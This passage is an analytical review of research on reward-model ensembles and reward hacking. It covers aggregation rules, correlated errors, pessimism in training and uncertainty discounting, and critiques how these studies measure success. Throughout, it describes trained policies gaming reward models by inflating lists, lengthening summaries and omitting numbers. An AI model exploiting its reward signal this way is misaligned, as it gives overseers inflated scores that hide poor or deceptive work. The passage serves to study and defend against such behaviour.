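Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles did not prevent. On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the training data contained a list in a certain format. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean, the share rose to around 50%. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

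Another rule might have helped with lists, because only three of the five policies trained on single members used them as often as the ensemble's policy did. Training on any single member had a similar effect on summary length and missing numbers, so taking the minimum of their scores would have rewarded the same tricks.

The amount of protection that an ensemble offers depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, begin with a standard formula. Suppose $J$ members each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances and divides by $J^2$:

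$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of members, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent members that would give an equally accurate average. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2.

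In one of their audits, four reward models from three families of language model were worth only about 1.5 models. The audit used best-of-32 selection on responses from two small chatbots and measured error against another reward model. Going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality by 33% for one chatbot and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best of the 32 shrank by only 10% and 16%. Adding models therefore made the scores more accurate but improved the choices much less. Some of the difference may be due to which particular models were in the sets compared.

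Disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Write each member's error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the members and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Averaging reduces the individual errors but does not change $c$, and disagreement depends only on the individual errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general result. For any set of scores, if the true quality of each response were higher by some amount $h$ and every member's error were lower by $h$, the scores would be the same, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases.

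Three reward models in an ensemble might all give a long summary a score of 5. Its true quality could be 5, or it could be 3, with all three models overrating it by 2 points because it is long. The mean, the median, the minimum, the variance penalty and the entropic rule all return 5 in both cases. A developer can discover the error only with information from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human ratings or answers that a computer can check.

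Outside information also contains errors. If a developer compares the members with a single noisy judge, the judge's errors cannot be distinguished from an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent and measuring how the members' apparent errors vary together under both. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single judge with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, and two judges gave 0.62.

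Real judges may not be good enough to measure shared error. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families on candidate answers. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to favour opposite answers. Most moral questions are open-ended, so a developer may be unable to measure shared error where it matters most.

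Afrin and Shihab also limit how much a search can exploit errors in the ensemble's average score. If $v$ bounds the spread of these errors, the score of the response selected from $K$ candidates overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any offset common to all candidates. Going from 32 candidates to 12,500 raises this limit from 2.6 to 4.3 times $\sqrt{v}$. The guarantee assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, so it doesn't cover the meaningless reply with a score of 1000. It also doesn't generally cover reinforcement learning, in which the policy can move towards responses whose scores are too high.

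### Six rules on the same answers

Afrin and Shihab also compared aggregation rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer.

| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 9 |
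| Weighted combination that tries to remove shared errors | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted to reduce correlated error | 13 |

None of these differences from the mean is large enough to rule out chance. The effect of ensemble size was clearer. The mean of all five members selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single member did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

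The rules also differed in how much they overstated the quality of the selected answer. The best single member overstated it more than the mean did, as did every rule except the one that reduces correlated error. This gives little support to the minimum and the disagreement penalty as defences against inflated scores. But the test selected from only 32 answers per problem, an even milder search than Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64, so it is weak evidence about the intense optimisation under which the mean failed in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

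### Other kinds of caution

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that limiting how far a policy moves early in training, another form of caution, can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairwise choices and no separate reward model. They set the parameter that keeps the policy close to the starting model at 0.31, 1 and 2.38, where higher values are more cautious. They then trained each resulting model further on mathematics problems, using the mean of three reward models. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods when the learned score had grown more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. The totals were 31, 43 and 146 respectively, so hacking was worst after the most cautious start.

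The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The second stage also had a KL penalty that grew with the same setting, so the runs differed in two ways. For most of training, accuracy had grown more than the learned score, which is the opposite of hacking. In the least cautious run, the gap reached about −3 million, presumably because the formula divides by a starting value that can be close to zero.

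Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that caution narrows the policy's range of responses, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But entropy, their measure of this range, was almost the same in all three models (0.81 to 0.82), and the derivation in their appendix implies that entropy should rise with caution. Since every run used the mean rule, the experiment also can't show whether another aggregation rule would have helped.

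Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a different formula for penalising disagreement, which divides an action's average estimated value by 1 plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated human annotators. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal but could also collect 4 points at each of three trap squares, which represented flaws in the reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

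Singha's agent earned only 1.23 points per episode, compared with 166 for the standard agent. Avoiding traps should lower the total, but the agent's 274 trap visits alone would bring in about 11 points per episode, so it must have lost most of that elsewhere and probably seldom reached the goal. Another table for the same grid gives 10 trap visits instead of 274, which makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret, although the reduction there is also about 93%.

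Singha reports that the method also kept two simulated walking robots close to their intended behaviour. For the two-legged robot, the target was a return of 110, close to the 108 that a separately trained reference policy achieved with a penalty for jerky joint movements. This is a loose test, because a robot could reach the same return while moving badly.

Singha's formula is also risky for learned scores, which have no natural zero. If uncertainty is measured by the standard deviation of the members' scores, with a multiple of 1, the formula gives A 0.84, B 1.52 and C 3 in the grandfather example, so C wins. If every member's scores were 10 points lower, the results would be −0.84, −2.28 and −7, and A, the deceptive message, would win. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so more disagreement raises the result whenever the average is below zero. Singha's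 proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes a positive average.

### What a single true reward leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers measured success against one standard that they treated as correct. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model and a prompted language model, and the mathematics experiments used the right answers. Singha defined the traps as mistakes. This is a sensible way to study error, but we can't use it to judge which rule handles a conflict of values well.

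If the three scores for each response to the grandfather's family were free of error, the experiment would only show how the large reward model that defines true quality combines comfort, the user's wishes and honesty. If that model averaged them, the mean rule would get a perfect result by choosing A. If it took the lowest of the three, the worst-case rule would get a perfect result by choosing C.

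Coste and colleagues imitate human disagreement by flipping some choices at random, as if raters had made mistakes, so a rule does well if the flipped choices have little influence on the result. But if a quarter of real raters objected to deceiving patients on principle, a rule that gave their choices equally little influence would be overriding their objections.

A better experiment would train a policy against imperfect models of comfort, the user's wishes and honesty, and use a more reliable judge to track each quality separately. If the learned honesty score kept rising under the worst-case rule while real honesty stayed flat, the policy would be exploiting the honesty model. If real honesty rose and comfort fell, the rule would be trading one value for another, and people would have to decide whether the trade was right. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues came close to this design by requiring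 a successful response to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they reported a combined success rate and so had already decided how the two should count.
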